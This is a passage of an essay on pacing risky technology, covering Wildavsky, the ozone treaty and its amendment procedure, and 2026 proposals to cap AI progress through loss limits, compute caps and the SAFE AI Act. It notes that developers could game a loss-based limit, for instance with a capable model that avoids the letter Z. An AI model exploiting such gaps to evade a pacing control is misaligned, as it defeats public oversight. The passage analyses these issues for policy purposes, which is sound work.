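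Unregulated firms may adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that sector-specific taxes could correct this. Where governments cannot set such taxes, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough may help.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about a new technology equally fast however few sectors use it. They also point out that people can recognise many misuses before everyone has adopted a technology. But if people learn only by using a technology, a society that delays adoption will learn little by waiting.

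In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until its makers have shown that it is safe. He argued that nobody can show this in advance, because the same things usually bring both safety and danger. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it the rest of the time. A society that forbids whatever might do harm loses protections it has not discovered yet and the wealth that pays for hospitals and solid buildings. Wildavsky therefore generally preferred building the ability to recover from harm (resilience) to trying to prevent it (anticipation). He favored anticipation only where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

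Wildavsky's argument and the model have more in common than they seem to, since a gradual start is a series of trials in places where errors do the least harm. His argument is persuasive when errors are small and people discover them quickly, but faster change makes it harder to discover them before the next products arrive. Suppose a harm takes five years to appear. An industry that releases a new generation of products every three years will launch one more before it learns about the harm, while an industry that releases one every year will launch at least four. The faster industry runs more trials but learns less from each one before starting the next.

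Even when technology changes at an ordinary pace, trial and error can fail for decades. Around 1930, American chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace refrigerator gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and for more than 40 years experience supported using more of them.

### How the world protected the ozone layer

The warning came from theory. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their calculation that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The response took place in steps:

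| Step | Year | Years after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The United States bans most aerosol sprays that use CFCs | 1978 | 4 |
| Governments agree in Vienna to cooperate, without setting limits | 1985 | 11 |
| Governments agree on the Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 13 |
| Rich countries stop making nearly all CFCs | 1996 | 22 |
| Developing countries do the same | 2010 | 36 |

A British team in Antarctica discovered the ozone hole with a ground instrument and reported it in 1985. A NASA satellite had measured the same low values, but NASA's software had marked them as probable errors, and its scientists were still checking them. AI tools that monitor for new dangers could repeat this mistake, because a reading unlike any before it looks much like an error.

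Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 without waiting for scientific certainty, two weeks before scientists released results from research flights that closely linked the ozone hole to chlorine. Several conditions made this easier. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world's total. American producers had already lost most of their domestic aerosol market, wanted their foreign rivals to face the same limits, and expected to sell the substitutes. Rich countries used most of the CFCs and feared skin cancer among their own citizens, so the people who paid for the treaty were also protecting themselves. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and later a fund to help with the cost, and restrictions on trade with non-members removed most of the advantage of staying out.

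The first version of the treaty was too weak, since it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it also provided for scientific reviews at least every four years and allowed members to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. If they cannot reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the new limit binds all members without being ratified again. The members voted in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Because governments had agreed in advance to be bound by these decisions, they saved years on ratification, the slowest stage.

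This is the best feature to copy, but the other conditions are rarer. AI tools might have helped chemists find substitutes sooner, though companies would still have had to spend years testing them for toxicity. A country could also gain a military advantage by secretly breaking a treaty on a new weapon, which no country could do by secretly making spray cans.

### Proposals to limit the pace itself

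If institutions cannot speed up enough, people can try to slow technology down. In 2026 the debate about AI moved from pausing its development to "pacing" it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes, and slowing it when more speed would overwhelm institutions. Leicht thinks some attempt at pacing is likely, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies nevertheless signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

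The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the first American bill to take up the idea directly. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office promises a law "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a federal testing body, CAISI, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing the models. The government could halt dangerous models almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

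A limit on capabilities also needs a way to measure them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Loss can be converted to perplexity, which equals e^loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words or parts of words. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a set level of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

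Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and behave well. This omission can be large, as Lorica (2026) shows in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They might also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

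Developers could also cheat a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still think such a limit would do some good as one measure among several.

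*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the effort companies put into capabilities research instead of its results. Companies could use no more than 15% of their computing power for this research, down from 64% in the paper's example. They would disclose how they use their computers, and auditors would check these disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and say governments should use that year to agree on a more lasting arrangement.

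These proposals mainly concern AI that helps to build better AI. If AI stayed narrow, they would delay the next generation of tools, but laboratories would go on inventing things with the present one. Slowing other technologies means limiting the release of products, which approval offices already do. If an office must approve every new pesticide and can review 30 a year, at most 30 a year reach the fields, however many laboratories design. The rest wait in a queue instead of causing problems in the soil. But most software and many business methods need no approval, so they would still arrive as fast as people could invent them.

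### What slowing down and hurrying up cost

Some products in such a queue are good. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain from 1975 because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. But related drugs without this fault did save lives after heart attacks, and the FDA approved the first of them for that purpose in 1981. American caution therefore protected some patients from practolol but also delayed safer drugs that would have saved others. Slowing all technologies equally also leaves a society exposed to existing dangers for longer, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, so the case for slowing particular technologies is stronger.

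If one company or country slows down, its rivals may not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports legal speed limits on AI but rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This worry is reasonable, although Amodei runs Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in avoiding a pause. Anthropic's own conduct illustrates the pressure from rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that waited that long alone would delay its own work without slowing anyone else's.

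Lifland and colleagues reply that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal their methods. This may be true while America leads, but it doesn't apply to a rival that is level or ahead. The objection also matters less outside military technology. A country that takes an extra year to review a pesticide loses some crops. Once its own companies face strict rules, they may also lobby for the same rules abroad, as CFC producers did.

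Faster institutions can make worse decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers met some deadlines by checking less, and this harmed patients.

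Institutions can also lose people's trust if they rush the work of winning consent. In 2018 the French government pressed on with steep rises in its carbon tax, which fell hard on people who had to drive to work. After weeks of "yellow vest" protests, the government cancelled the next rise. It had decided quickly and had a tax system ready to carry out the decision, but because it skipped the argument about who should pay, the rate was still at its 2018 level in 2025.
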